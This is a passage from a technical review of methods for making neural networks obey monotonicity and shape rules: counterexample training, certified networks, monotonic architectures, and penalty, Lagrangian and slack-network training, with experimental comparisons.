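| | Both | 98.9% | 33% |

So under ordinary training, about half the cars in Auto MPG had a counterexample, as did nearly all the heart patients when the solver could change both features. These rates don't measure the size of the violations, since any drop counts. A single dip can give many records a counterexample. In the example above, the prediction falls only between 120 and 140, but the patient would have a counterexample whether their value was 120, 130 or 140.

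### Training on the counterexamples

COMET adds the counterexamples to the training data and continues training. It repeats the search for every batch of records because the network changes, so counterexamples do not stay in the data once the network obeys the rule on them.

The counterexamples need labels, but nobody knows the correct ones. For regression, Sivaraman and colleagues average the network's predictions for the record and its two counterexamples, and use this average as the label for all three. If a network predicts prices of 200, 180 and 160 for a house with two, three and four rooms, each version gets the label 180. This pulls the predictions towards a flat line, so the network has to learn the upward slope from the original labels.

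For classification, COMET gives each counterexample the same label as the original record. The rule supports some of these labels, but the others are guesses. If a patient with a blood pressure of 130 has heart disease, the rule supports labelling the copy at 140 as ill. COMET also labels the copy at 120 as ill, which the rule doesn't support. The researchers call their labelling a heuristic and justify it by the results.

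The training reduced the number of test counterexamples by 62% on average over the 11 combinations of data and features. It removed all of them for one feature of the Adult data, but in general some remained. When the solver could change both heart disease features, about two thirds of the test patients still had a counterexample after training.

Prediction error also fell on both regression datasets. The largest improvement was on Boston Housing, where training on counterexamples for the crime rate lowered the mean squared error from 14.37 to 11.66. The standard deviations over the three splits were 2.4 and 2.9, so the improvement is suggestive but not conclusive. Part of it may also come from the 40 extra epochs (passes through the data) of training, because the comparison is with the original network, not one trained equally long without counterexamples. Accuracy on the two classification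 datasets changed by at most one percentage point.

Fewer counterexamples did not always mean better predictions. In their main tests, Sivaraman and colleagues kept the version of the network that best fit the training data. When they instead kept the version with the fewest counterexamples, the corrected predictions (described next) had higher error than the original network's on both regression datasets.

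### An envelope that corrects predictions

Since training leaves some violations, COMET also corrects each prediction at run time. It can use an *upper envelope*, which replaces the prediction with the highest one at the same or a lower value of the feature, or a *lower envelope*, which uses the lowest prediction at the same or a higher value. For the patient above, they give:

| Pressure | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
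|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Upper envelope | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Lower envelope | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The upper envelope is monotonic whatever the network predicts. At a pressure of 130, it is the highest prediction for any pressure up to 130. At 140, the candidates include all of those predictions and some new ones, so the highest cannot be lower than before. The lower envelope is the lowest prediction for any pressure at or above the input, so raising the pressure only removes candidates and the lowest prediction cannot fall.

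With several monotonic features, the solver has to change them together. Suppose a network should increase in two features and predicts 0.4 at (1, 5), 0.5 at (3, 3) and less at the other points searched. Changing one feature at a time from (3, 5) reaches (3, 3), so the corrected prediction is 0.5. The same search from (7, 5) reaches (1, 5) but not (3, 3), which differs in both features, so the corrected prediction falls to 0.4 even though the first feature rose from 3 to 7. A joint search from (7, 5) includes (3, 3) and gives 0.5.

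COMET uses whichever envelope fits the training data better. On its own, the correction changed the error very little, from 9.33 to 9.63 on Auto MPG with all three features and from 14.37 to 14.02 on Boston Housing with the crime rate. Combined with training on counterexamples, it lowered the errors to 8.81 and 11.07. The corrected predictions always obey the rule within the allowed range of the features, even though the network itself still breaks it.

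Every prediction requires a solver call. For Auto MPG, whose network had three layers of 12 neurons, the correction took a few seconds. Searching the whole region for the worst pair of inputs took much longer, 48.29 minutes for one feature, because neither input is known in advance, whereas the correction starts with one of them. The correction time increases with network size. In a test of networks with up to three layers of 128 neurons, the times are plotted on an axis that extends to 120 seconds.

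Reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, saw speed as the main weakness. One pointed out that the solver might not finish in a reasonable time, which partly undermines the guarantee. Another considered the method useful mainly for offline evaluation, where no one is waiting for an answer. Sivaraman and colleagues reply that even heavy computation is justified if a violation would cause safety, ethical or legal problems. That may be persuasive for a loan decision that takes days, but it doesn't help with drones, which they mention as a possible use and which have to adjust their speed immediately.

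A reviewer also worried that one outlier could distort every prediction. For example, if a person with no income had a high credit rating, the upper envelope might give everyone a high rating. The researchers answer that COMET builds the envelope on the learned network, not on the data, so a single record has little effect. When they added records that contradicted the rule, equal to 1% of the data, COMET did at least as well as the ordinary network in every test. An error the network has learned can still spread. If the network wrongly predicted 0.50 at a pressure of 110 in the example, the upper envelope would be at least 0.50 at every higher pressure. The lower envelope would reduce that prediction to 0.25, so choosing between the two envelopes gives some protection.

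### Raising the penalty until the proof succeeds

Certified Monotonic Neural Networks, the method of Liu and colleagues, needs a solver only during training. It works in three steps:

1. Train the network with a slope penalty at random points, starting with a penalty weight λ of 1.
2. Use a mixed-integer program to find the lowest slope for any monotonic feature in the whole input region.
3. If this slope is zero or higher, stop. Otherwise, multiply λ by 10 and train again.

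The penalty only has to make the proof likely to succeed. If the random points miss a violation, as in the previous section, the solver finds a negative slope and the loop continues. Trying many networks doesn't weaken the final proof, but no theorem guarantees that the loop ends. In tests on two networks, the lowest slope generally rose with λ.

Their modified penalty, as printed, seems to contain an error. It replaces max(0, −slope)² with max(b, −slope)², where b is a small positive number. That formula stays constant until the slope falls below −b, so it would not discourage small violations. Pushing slopes safely above zero would require max(0, b − slope)².

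The solver keeps a lower bound on the slope as it works, and it can stop before finding the exact minimum if the bound reaches zero, because the slope then cannot be negative anywhere. In the two-neuron example, letting the switches take fractional values gives a lower bound of −0.5, at x = 0 with the first switch at 0 and the second at 0.5. This bound is too low to prove monotonicity, so the solver checks the second switch off and on separately. If it is off, the slope is at least 0. If it is on, x is at least 1, so the first switch is also on and the slope is 1. The slope is nonnegative in both cases, which completes the proof.

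That network would fail a simpler test of only the signs of the weights, because the path through the second neuron has a negative weight. Such paths were common in the networks that Liu and colleagues certified. In one of them, 42,972 of 100,000 paths from monotonic inputs to the output were negative.

### Checking deep networks two layers at a time

For a network with one hidden layer, the slope is a sum with one term for each neuron that is on. In a deeper network, each term belongs to a path through several neurons and counts only if all of them are on. The direct method needs a new on/off variable for every path, so a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons needs 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 of these variables. Liu and colleagues say that the solvers of the time could not solve this problem within time limits such as an hour.

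They therefore divide a deep network into blocks of two layers and check each block separately. If every block is monotonic, so is the whole network, since no block can turn an increase into a decrease. But a monotonic network can contain blocks that fail the check. For example, if two blocks each flip the sign of their input, both fail, but the network outputs x unchanged, so it is monotonic. To avoid such cases, they apply the slope penalty to every block during training.

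Features outside the rule must be able to raise or lower the output, so the method lets half of the neurons in every second layer respond freely to them and disconnects those neurons from the monotonic features. For the blog data, it also compresses the features outside the rule into 10 numbers, because random points would cover a 276-dimensional space too sparsely.

Checking a two-layer network with 100 neurons in the first layer took less than 4 seconds on a computer with 48 processor cores. Liu and colleagues consider exact solutions impractical when there are around 1,000 switches. COMET's search for the worst pair took far longer on a smaller network, but the two times aren't directly comparable because COMET's search involved more layers, a different solver and a different question.

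### Accuracy of the certified networks

Liu and colleagues compared their networks with other monotonic models on COMPAS, blog posts, about half a million Lending Club loans, and chest X-rays. They averaged the results over three runs. For the X-rays, the predicted chance of disease should not fall as the patient's age or number of follow-up examinations rises. One of the other models, the deep lattice network, combines look-up tables whose entries must increase in the required direction.

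| Method | COMPAS accuracy | Blog error (RMSE) | Loan accuracy | X-ray accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic boosted trees | 68.5% | 0.176 | 63.7% | 64.4% |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 0.161 | 65.1% | 65.4% |
| Non-negative weights | 67.3% | 0.168 | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| Certified network | 68.8% | 0.158 | 65.2% | 66.3% |

The certified networks had the best result on all four datasets, though mostly by small margins. On the X-rays, the advantage came from adjusting the image-processing part of the model during training, which the trees and the lattice network could not do. When Liu and colleagues kept that part fixed for the certified network too, its accuracy fell to 62.3%, below all the others in the table. The comparison doesn't include a network trained without the rule, so it doesn't show whether making the network provably monotonic reduced its accuracy.

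A more recent method, *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025), can certify deep networks without checking their layers. It adds two small networks that set a lower and an upper limit on each value the deep network passes to its final layer. If the limits are 0.2 and 0.4 and the deep network computes 0.7, the final layer receives 0.4. The solver leaves out the deep network and checks the rule for every value within the limits. If the rule holds for all of them, it holds for the complete model.

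The difficulty of the proof therefore depends on the small networks, whose size the developer can choose. However, the solver can raise false alarms, because it also checks values that the deep network never produces. Francobaldi and colleagues report accuracy and running times competitive with those of methods built for a single kind of rule. They tested monotonicity only on synthetic data and used real data for rules about fairness and robustness.

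### As hard as certifying robustness

Better solvers can reduce these running times, but there may be no method that is fast on every network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) classifies the problem as co-NP-complete and concludes that checking an arbitrary trained network for monotonicity is exactly as hard as certifying its robustness, which means proving that no small change to an input changes the network's answer in a forbidden way.

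The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has yes-or-no unknowns and a list of conditions, and the question is whether any answers satisfy them all. One can build a ReLU network g(z) that outputs 0 everywhere if the puzzle has no solution and reaches 1 if it has one. Now add an input t between 0 and 1, and let the complete network output

max(0, g(z) − t)

If the puzzle has no solution, the output is always 0, so it never falls as t rises. If some z solves the puzzle, the output at that z falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1, which breaks the rule. A fast check for monotonicity would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known method does.

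Earlier work on rules extracted from networks had already established this result for ReLU networks. The 2026 paper gives a construction that uses only ReLU neurons and extends the argument to other networks. If the network uses smooth functions such as the sigmoid instead of ReLU, the check is at least as hard as proving that a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution. This helps explain why exact checkers usually require ReLU or similar functions. Liu and colleagues suggest bounding the slope of a smooth function between two step functions. This can still give a valid proof, but it may fail to prove that a monotonic network is monotonic.

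These results concern the worst case. Small networks can be much easier to check in practice, as Liu and colleagues' 4-second checks show. Because of the equivalence, developers can use existing robustness solvers to check monotonicity. They can also avoid the search by building a network that cannot break the rule.

### Networks that are monotonic by design

The simplest design makes every weight non-negative on every path from a monotonic feature to the output. The rule then holds for all inputs, including those outside the range of the data, so no solver is needed. *Learning to Bound* (2026) compares networks that estimate an upper limit for a probability, where the limit should never rise as more evidence arrives. An ordinary network broke this rule on 28.6% of tested pairs, and a network with positive weights broke it on none.

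The drawback is that with ReLU, the output can bend upwards but never level off, as described in the first section. Developers have often replaced ReLU with the sigmoid, which levels off at both ends. But then the output cannot rise above a fixed limit, and training can become very slow because a sigmoid's output barely changes near either end.

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, show that ReLU works if the weights are non-positive instead. Two negative weights in a row cancel, so an even number of layers still gives an increasing function. For example,

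1 − max(0, 1 − x)

uses a weight of −1 before the ReLU and another after it. The result rises with x up to 1 and then stays level, which non-negative weights with ReLU cannot produce. The researchers prove that four layers of this kind, if they are wide enough, can approximate any monotonic function.

In their final design, the weights can have either sign. Each layer multiplies its positive weights by ReLU(x) and its negative weights by ReLU(−x). Since ReLU(−x) falls as x rises, multiplying it by a negative weight gives a term that rises. Every layer is therefore monotonic whatever weights training produces, and training can determine where the function bends upwards and where it levels off.

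*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) guarantees monotonicity in networks of adjustable curves, the type Seow used to price catastrophe bonds. A list of numbers determines each curve, and the curve rises if every number is larger than the one before. The program computes the gaps between the numbers as exponentials, so the gaps stay positive as training adjusts them.

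The table compares these designs with the certified networks of 2020. Sill introduced the min-max network, which groups linear functions with non-negative weights, takes the maximum within each group, and then takes the minimum of those maximums.

| Method | COMPAS accuracy | Blog error (RMSE) | Loan accuracy | Auto MPG error (MSE) | Heart Disease accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified network | 68.8% | 0.158 | 65.2% | – | – |
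| Min-max network | 67.8% | 0.163 | 64.9% | 10.14 | 75% |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 0.154 | 65.2% | 10.31 | 89% |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 0.149 | 65.4% | 7.34 | 94% |
| Krasnov and colleagues | 69.6% | 0.154 | 65.5% | 6.7 | 89.6% |

On the three datasets with results for both, the newer designs predict at least as well as the certified networks and need no proof after training. Even plain non-negative weights with a sigmoid reached 69.3% on COMPAS, while Liu and colleagues reported 67.3% in 2020 for non-negative weights in the same structure as their own network. If that structure included ReLU, much of the gap could be because ReLU doesn't level off as its input grows. Their results therefore show that certification was more accurate than the designs they tested, but not that it is generally more accurate than building the rule into the network.

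Small differences in the table mean little, because the figures come from several papers. Sartor and colleagues list the same min-max results that Liu and colleagues and Sivaraman and colleagues published in 2020, so they probably did not retrain those networks. Krasnov and colleagues report an Auto MPG error of 6.7 ± 4.2, and that spread is too wide to separate their result from the others.

Comparisons can even disagree on which designs work. *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025) found that basic networks with positive weights did poorly on most of six public datasets, while min-max networks did considerably better. In the table above, the basic networks do better on four of the five datasets, and the two designs are nearly equal on the fifth, Auto MPG. The choice of activation function and how carefully the networks are trained may matter as much as the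 design.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) introduces the Max-Monotone Network to address the limited expressive power of networks with non-negative weights, and proves that it can approximate any monotonic function. This doesn't guarantee that training will find a good approximation or that a small network is enough.

Krasnov and colleagues calculate how much monotonicity can increase the output size of networks that turn each input into a list of numbers, with similar inputs getting similar lists. If none of these numbers can fall when an input rises, the list may need to be up to twice as long to keep the same groups of inputs apart. This is because a number that rises and falls can be split into a rising part and a falling part, and reversing the sign of the falling part gives two numbers that only rise.

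Monotonic networks can also make other rules easier to prove. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) subtracts one monotonic network from another. The difference can rise and fall, but its range is easy to bound. If each input lies between a lowest and a highest value, the output cannot exceed the first network's output at the highest values minus the second network's output at the lowest. Swapping the two sets of values gives a lower bound.

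These limits can be too wide. For example, the function 1 − |x − 1| stays between 0 and 1 when x is between 0 and 2. Writing it as x − 2 max(0, x − 1) gives limits of −2 and 2, while another pair of monotonic functions gives −1 and 1. Fingerhut and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the distance between the limits during training. Their networks were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones in most tests. On a pendulum task, their three-layer networks explained 98.8% of the variation, compared with 99.4% for ordinary networks. Their method computed the limits orders of magnitude faster than standard verification tools.

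## Fixed penalties, multipliers and slack networks

Proofs and monotonic designs guarantee that a network obeys a rule, but they exist for only some rules and some networks. Otherwise, developers have to train the network to follow the rule, and since 2025 researchers have disagreed about how to weight the rule in training. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty weight is often the wrong choice when a model must meet a requirement, and recommend methods such as multipliers. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon find that multipliers share a weakness with penalties, and train a second network to avoid it.

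### A multiplier that grows while the network breaks the rule

Suppose the labels favour a drop of 3 percentage points in predicted risk between the two inputs of a perturbed pair, but the rule allows no drop. Let v be the drop and ½(v − 3)² the task loss, which is lowest at v = 3. The best prediction that obeys the rule has v = 0.

With the plain pair penalty, λ × max(0, v), the total loss is lowest at v = 3 − λ for weights up to 3, and at exactly 0 for any larger weight. With a squared penalty, ½λ × max(0, v)², it is lowest at v = 3/(1 + λ), which is 1 for λ = 2 and 0.03 for λ = 99 but never reaches 0. In a real problem, the developer does not know in advance how large the weight must be for the plain penalty to bring v to 0.

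*Lagrangian training* searches for that weight while the network learns. It adds μ × v to the task loss, where μ is a multiplier, and updates the multiplier after each round:

μ ← max(0, μ + η × v)

η is the step size. With η = 0.5 and the multiplier μ starting at 0, the first drop is 3, so μ rises to 1.5. The drop then shrinks to 1.5 and μ rises to 2.25. Over many rounds, μ approaches 3 and the drop approaches 0. If μ overshoots to 4, the predicted risk rises by 1 point, and the next update lowers μ to 3.5. *Inequality-Constrained Optimization via Sliding Mode Control* (Hoteit, Centorrino and Balta, 2026) describes such a multiplier as an integral controller, which adds up past errors and corrects in proportion to the total.

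The *augmented Lagrangian* also includes a squared penalty. While the pair breaks the rule, the loss is ½(v − 3)² + μv + ½λv², and the update uses λ as its step size: μ ← max(0, μ + λv). With λ = 2, the loss is lowest at v = (3 − μ)/3, which gives:

| Round | Multiplier μ | Remaining drop v | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 0.11 | 2.89 |
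| 4 | 2.89 | 0.04 | 2.96 |

Without a multiplier, a squared penalty with λ = 2 would stay at a drop of 1, and reaching the drop of round 4 would require λ = 80. The loss would then curve 27 times as sharply around its minimum, and training would need much smaller steps to avoid overshooting. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), the advantage of the augmented method is that the multiplier eases the numerical trouble that a very large squared penalty causes.

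These calculations minimise the loss fully in every round. Network training usually takes only one or a few steps between multiplier updates, so the multiplier and the predictions can oscillate.

### The case against fixed weights

Ramirez and colleagues use "fixed penalty" to mean a loss that adds the constrained quantity itself, without cutting it off at zero, so it keeps rewarding the network for exceeding the requirement. They exclude penalties that apply only to violations, such as the pair penalty, from their criticism.

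Their first argument is that some problems have no correct weight. One example is to find the angle x between 0 and 90 degrees that minimizes cos x while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is 30 degrees, but no weight λ puts the minimum of the loss cos x + λ sin x there. For every weight below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, which breaks the limit. For every weight above 1, it is at 0 degrees, which obeys the limit but gives the largest possible cosine.

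A plain multiplier also fails on this problem, because it either oscillates or gets stuck at an endpoint. Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer for all the limits they tested by damping the multiplier's updates, which is equivalent to using the augmented Lagrangian. A penalty applied only to the amount by which sin x exceeds 0.5 would also work, since any weight above about 1.73 puts the minimum at exactly 30 degrees.

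The second argument is that weights are hard to tune. Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 400 points, half in each of two classes, and required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for the first class. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for a multiplier. Some of the results were:

| Value | As fixed weight: average probability | As fixed weight: accuracy | As step size: average probability | As step size: accuracy |
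|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

Training reached the target, to within a small fraction of a percentage point, with 15 of the 20 step sizes but with none of the fixed weights. Fixed weights up to 1 left the average too low, and those of 2.15 or more pushed it too high and reduced accuracy. The step size mainly affects how fast the multiplier reaches its final value, which was 1.83 in the successful runs, while a fixed weight determines the result of training.

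Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid might contain a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. The result also depends on the lack of a cut-off. If the penalty had applied only to the shortfall below 70%, any weight somewhat above 1.83 would probably have stopped the average near that target, because going above it would bring no further benefit. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against weighted sums without a cut-off, but much weaker evidence against pair penalties.

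In another test, they wanted an image classifier to use at most half of its weights. They trained seven networks with different fixed penalties before one came within a percentage point of that target. They warn that overshooting the target can hurt performance, though the network that kept only 25.3% of its weights still classified 99.97% of the training images correctly. Multipliers added about 5% to the training time in the first task and under 2% in the second, so one run with a multiplier takes far less time than seven runs without one.

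Their third argument is about accountability. An auditor can check whether a model meets the limit "the predicted risk may drop by at most 0.001", but cannot tell from "λ = 10" how well the model obeys the rule.

Ramirez and colleagues also answer five objections. They accept that a penalty is suitable when a property is preferred but not required. They also accept that fixed penalties are simple and often adequate, but reply that an acceptable compromise is not the same as meeting a requirement. Another objection is that constrained training can oscillate or diverge. They answer that this calls for better methods, since a fixed penalty only moves the difficulty to choosing the weight. The erratic Lagrangian baseline in the DeepCTRL experiments showed that the instability is real. Finally, they agree that a network may meet a requirement on its training data and break it on new data, but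 reply that penalties have the same problem.

### Satisfaction on training and test images

Lanzillotta, Albisani and colleagues (2026) measured this gap between training and test data in *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach*. They share the view of Ramirez and colleagues but penalise violations with a weight that grows after every pass through the data. Their network had to recognise handwritten digits and reconstruct each image from 20 numbers, keeping the mean squared error of every image at or below 0.01. For comparison, they trained networks with a fixed weight on the reconstruction error and no 0.01 limit.

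| Penalty weight | Training images within the limit | Test images within the limit | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 16.8% | 18.0% | 97.7% |
| Fixed at 100 | 68.5% | 68.6% | 97.1% |
| Fixed at 1,000 | 85.2% | 82.5% | 95.5% |
| From 10, growing 1% per pass | 51.9% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| From 100, growing 1% per pass | 77.7% | 73.8% | 96.5% |
| From 100, growing 2% per pass | 84.2% | 74.6% | 95.3% |
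| From 1,000, growing 1% per pass | 84.4% | 74.3% | 94.9% |

The heaviest fixed weight did best on test images. It kept 8 percentage points more of them within the limit than the penalty that started at 100 and grew by 2%, and its accuracy was slightly higher. The two had been almost equal on the training images.

The cut-off probably explains the difference. The growing penalty stops reducing an image's error once it is within the limit, so many training images end up just below 0.01, and similar test images can fall just above it. The fixed penalty keeps reducing the error, which leaves a buffer. The average test error was 0.0067 with the fixed weight of 1,000 and 0.0083 with the growing one. Lanzillotta and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method doesn't reduce reconstruction error further than necessary, but the further reduction helped on new images. A developer who uses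 a pair penalty can create a similar buffer with a margin.

They also compared linear and squared penalties in preliminary tests. The squared penalty tended to leave tiny violations on all the images, as in the calculation above, while the linear one reduced many to exactly zero. They used the linear penalty, although their proof covers the squared one. The proof shows that, under certain conditions, training approaches a solution that meets the limits on the training data as the penalty weight grows without bound. They state that this gives no guarantee for new data.

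### A monotonic fit with 100 random seeds

Wiedemann and colleagues compared penalties, multipliers and their own method on a curve with one input between −1 and 1. The true curve rises from about 0 to 4.13, falls slightly to 3.87 across the middle third, and then rises to 6.93. The training data were 100 points on this curve with random noise added. The networks had to learn a curve that never falls, so the rule was slightly false and conflicted with the labels.

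During training, the methods that penalise or constrain the slope checked it at 200 fixed grid points. Afterwards, Wiedemann and colleagues measured it at 10,000 points. The penalty's weight grew, up to a cap, while violations remained, so this was not a fixed penalty. The table gives averages over 100 runs, each with a different random seed for the networks' starting weights and the noise.

| Method | Fit error | Points with a negative slope | Worst negative slope | Runs without violations |
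|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.078 | 24% | 1.2 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0.092 | 0.6% | 0.0003 | 2 |
| Plain Lagrangian | 0.091 | 2.0% | 0.0017 | 2 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.093 | 0.5% | 0.0002 | 73 |
| Slack network | 0.096 | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Monotonic architecture | 0.085 | 0% | 0 | 100 |

The penalty left violations in 98 of 100 runs, but they were tiny. Based on their average size, the curve fell by a total of about 0.000002 in a typical run, compared with 0.28 without the rule. A doctor would not notice such a drop in a predicted risk. It matters only when a later calculation or proof needs the rule to hold exactly.

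A larger margin might also have removed most of these violations. All the methods that enforced the rule through training used a minimum target slope of 0.000001, while the worst slopes under the penalty averaged −0.0003. A target of 0.001 would have left more room for error, with little effect on a curve that rises by about 3.5 per unit on average.

The monotonic architecture, a version of the design by Sartor and colleagues, fitted the data best among the methods that never broke the rule. The fit error is the average distance from the noisy training points, so a model can lower it by fitting the noise, and it does not measure accuracy on new data.

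### Drift back into violation

Wiedemann and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to *constraint drift*. Once the slope at a point satisfies the rule, the penalty there and its gradient are both zero. The task loss still pulls the slope downwards in the middle of this curve. The slope falls below zero, the penalty pushes it back, and the cycle repeats. When training stops, some slopes happen to be below zero. Plots of the last 500 passes through the data show slopes crossing zero in this way with the penalty and with both Lagrangian methods.

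Multipliers don't prevent this, because the multiplier for a point falls towards zero while the rule holds there by a margin. Hoteit and colleagues propose a solver that avoids this in principle by keeping the product of each multiplier and the corresponding margin at a small positive constant, so no multiplier reaches zero. They tested it on problems such as classifying flowers and completing images, but not on monotonic rules.

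The slack network of Wiedemann and colleagues keeps a gradient in a different way. In optimisation, slack is the amount by which a constraint holds. They train a second network s(x) whose output is always positive, and add a loss for the difference between that output and the main network's slope. In its basic form, the loss at each point is

½(f′(x) − s(x))²

Suppose the slope at some point is 0.02 and the slack network outputs 0.05. An ordinary penalty would be zero, but this loss still pulls the slope up towards 0.05, away from the boundary, and pulls the slack network's output down towards 0.02.

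The method works only because the slack network cannot match every positive slope exactly. If it could, the difference between its output and the slope would be zero wherever the rule holds, and the loss would reduce to a squared penalty. The size of the slack network therefore has to be chosen carefully. With 256 units per layer, one type of slack network collapsed to zero and forced the main network towards a constant output. Another type, built from sine waves, did not collapse at any size tested.

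Wiedemann and colleagues tested their explanation on a problem with no labels and therefore no task loss. The network had to learn a *barrier certificate*, a function that separates the safe starting states of a moving system from its unsafe states and so proves that the system never passes from one to the other. An ordinary penalty removed all measured violations within about 2,000 steps. The parameters then stopped changing, because the penalty was zero and there was no task loss.

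This fits the idea that the task loss causes the drift, but the problem also differed from the curve-fitting task in its network, rule and number of inputs. Switching off the task loss partway through the original experiment would have been a cleaner test. The slack method was also less reliable than the penalty here. Slack networks built from sine waves succeeded with every seed at only three of the nine sizes tested, and another type failed at every size.

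### Violations between grid points and in more dimensions

Besides drift, gaps between the grid points can lead to violations. Wiedemann and colleagues repeated the monotonic fit with a main network built from sine waves, which can bend sharply between neighbouring grid points. The penalty fell to zero on the 200 grid points, but violations remained between them. The slope was negative at 1.6% of the 10,000 test points, and the steepest negative slope in each run averaged 0.38 in size, about a thousand times the figure for the first network. All 10 runs had violations.

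The slack network had no violations in any of the 10 runs, because it tends to produce smooth slopes and makes the main network smooth too. The augmented Lagrangian succeeded in only one run, with an average fit error of 2.0, although it had succeeded 73 times with the first network. The slack method's fit error was 0.071, compared with 0.081 for the monotonic architecture. But noise of this size puts the data an average of 0.08 away from the true curve, so an error of 0.071 probably means the network fitted some of the noise.

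All these results are for networks with a single input. To test more inputs, Wiedemann and colleagues used the rule that a function must be convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. They drew 10,000 new training points for the rule at every step and checked the finished networks at 10 million points. They did five runs for each number of inputs.

| Inputs | Penalty: points in violation | Penalty: runs without violations | Slack network: points in violation | Slack network: runs without violations |
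|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03% | 0 of 5 | 0% | 5 of 5 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0 of 5 | 0.00003% | 3 of 5 |
| 4 | 0.29% | 0 of 5 | 0.002% | 0 of 5 |
| 5 | 0.60% | 0 of 5 | 0.01% | 0 of 5 |

As the number of inputs grows, 10,000 points cover the space more thinly. The slack network still left far fewer violations than the penalty, but it no longer removed them all. Medical and credit datasets often have dozens of inputs, so removing every violation with one input is weak evidence that the slack network would do the same on them. A network that is convex by design always satisfied the rule, but its fit error was higher in every case. With five inputs, its error was 0.11, compared with 0.062 for the slack network.

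### Volatility surfaces

The main application in the slack paper comes from finance. An option's *implied volatility* is the size of future price swings implied by its market price. A volatility surface gives the implied volatility for every time to expiry and every strike price, the price at which the option's owner may buy or sell. One rule is a monotonic constraint that the total variance up to expiry must never fall as the time to expiry grows. A second rule restricts the surface's shape across strike prices. Breaking either rule would let traders make a riskless profit. It would also cause problems in a common pricing model, which divides one of the two constrained quantities by the other and must get a positive result.

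Wiedemann and colleagues trained a network on 251 daily sets of Nasdaq-100 option prices. The network turns a code of 32 numbers into a surface, so it can also generate new surfaces. They tested three groups of codes on a grid of 40,000 points per surface.

| Method | Fit error | Violations, 251 trained surfaces | Violations, 100 mixtures of two surfaces | Violations, 100 random surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
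| Penalty | 0.0100 | 0.056% | 0.033% | 0.049% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.0078 | 0.12% | 0.11% | 0.15% |
| Slack network | 0.0069 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The slack network had the best fit and no violations at about 18 million points. The penalty weight was capped at 100 because higher caps made training unstable, so weighting the rule more heavily was not an easy remedy.

Most of those 18 million points are close neighbours on the same surfaces. For a bank that generates new surfaces, the relevant sample is the 100 random ones. If none of 100 independent surfaces breaks a rule, the bank can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of such surfaces do. Wiedemann and colleagues point out that there is no guarantee that the rule holds between grid points, and they recommend architectures that guarantee it where suitable ones exist.

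### What theory promises on new data

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, ask when a requirement that holds on training data also holds on new data from the same source. They study average constraints, which limit the mean of a quantity such as the drop in predicted risk across all patients, and pointwise constraints, which limit that quantity for each patient.

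They prove that, with enough training data, a learner will probably keep the average within a small amount ε of its limit on new data and meet the pointwise constraint in all but a share ε of cases. The amount of data needed grows with the flexibility of the model and with 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as much data. By this measure, learning with constraints needs no more data than learning without them.

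For neural networks, the proof assumes that some network meets slightly stricter constraints, that the losses are convex functions of the network's output, and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss for any given multipliers. In practice, developers rarely train that thoroughly between multiplier updates. Chamon and Ribeiro themselves update the multipliers after each pass through the data. They note that their convergence guarantee no longer applies in that case, although the results were good.

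A model can satisfy an average constraint and still seriously violate the rule for some patients, just as the low average violations in the 1996 experiments could include serious individual ones. Without a cut-off at zero, a rise of 0.05 for half the patients also cancels a drop of 0.05 for the other half. With a cut-off, a mean drop of 0.001 implies that at most 2% of patients have a drop of 0.05 or more, but it still allows small drops for everyone or a very large drop for one patient in a thousand. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) add in *Everywhere Learning* that a model can meet each of several requirements on average even if no group of inputs satisfies them all.

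Chamon and Ribeiro tested a pointwise constraint on perturbed pairs. Their network predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the constraint required its prediction to stay nearly the same when they changed the person's recorded gender. Without the constraint, this change altered about 8% of test predictions. With a separate multiplier for each training case, the network was insensitive to the change for over 99% of the test set. They acknowledge that leaving gender out of the inputs would have been a simpler way to achieve this, but the multipliers also showed for whom the rule was hardest to satisfy. Non-white people, people born outside the United States and married people were overrepresented among the 20% of people with the largest multipliers.

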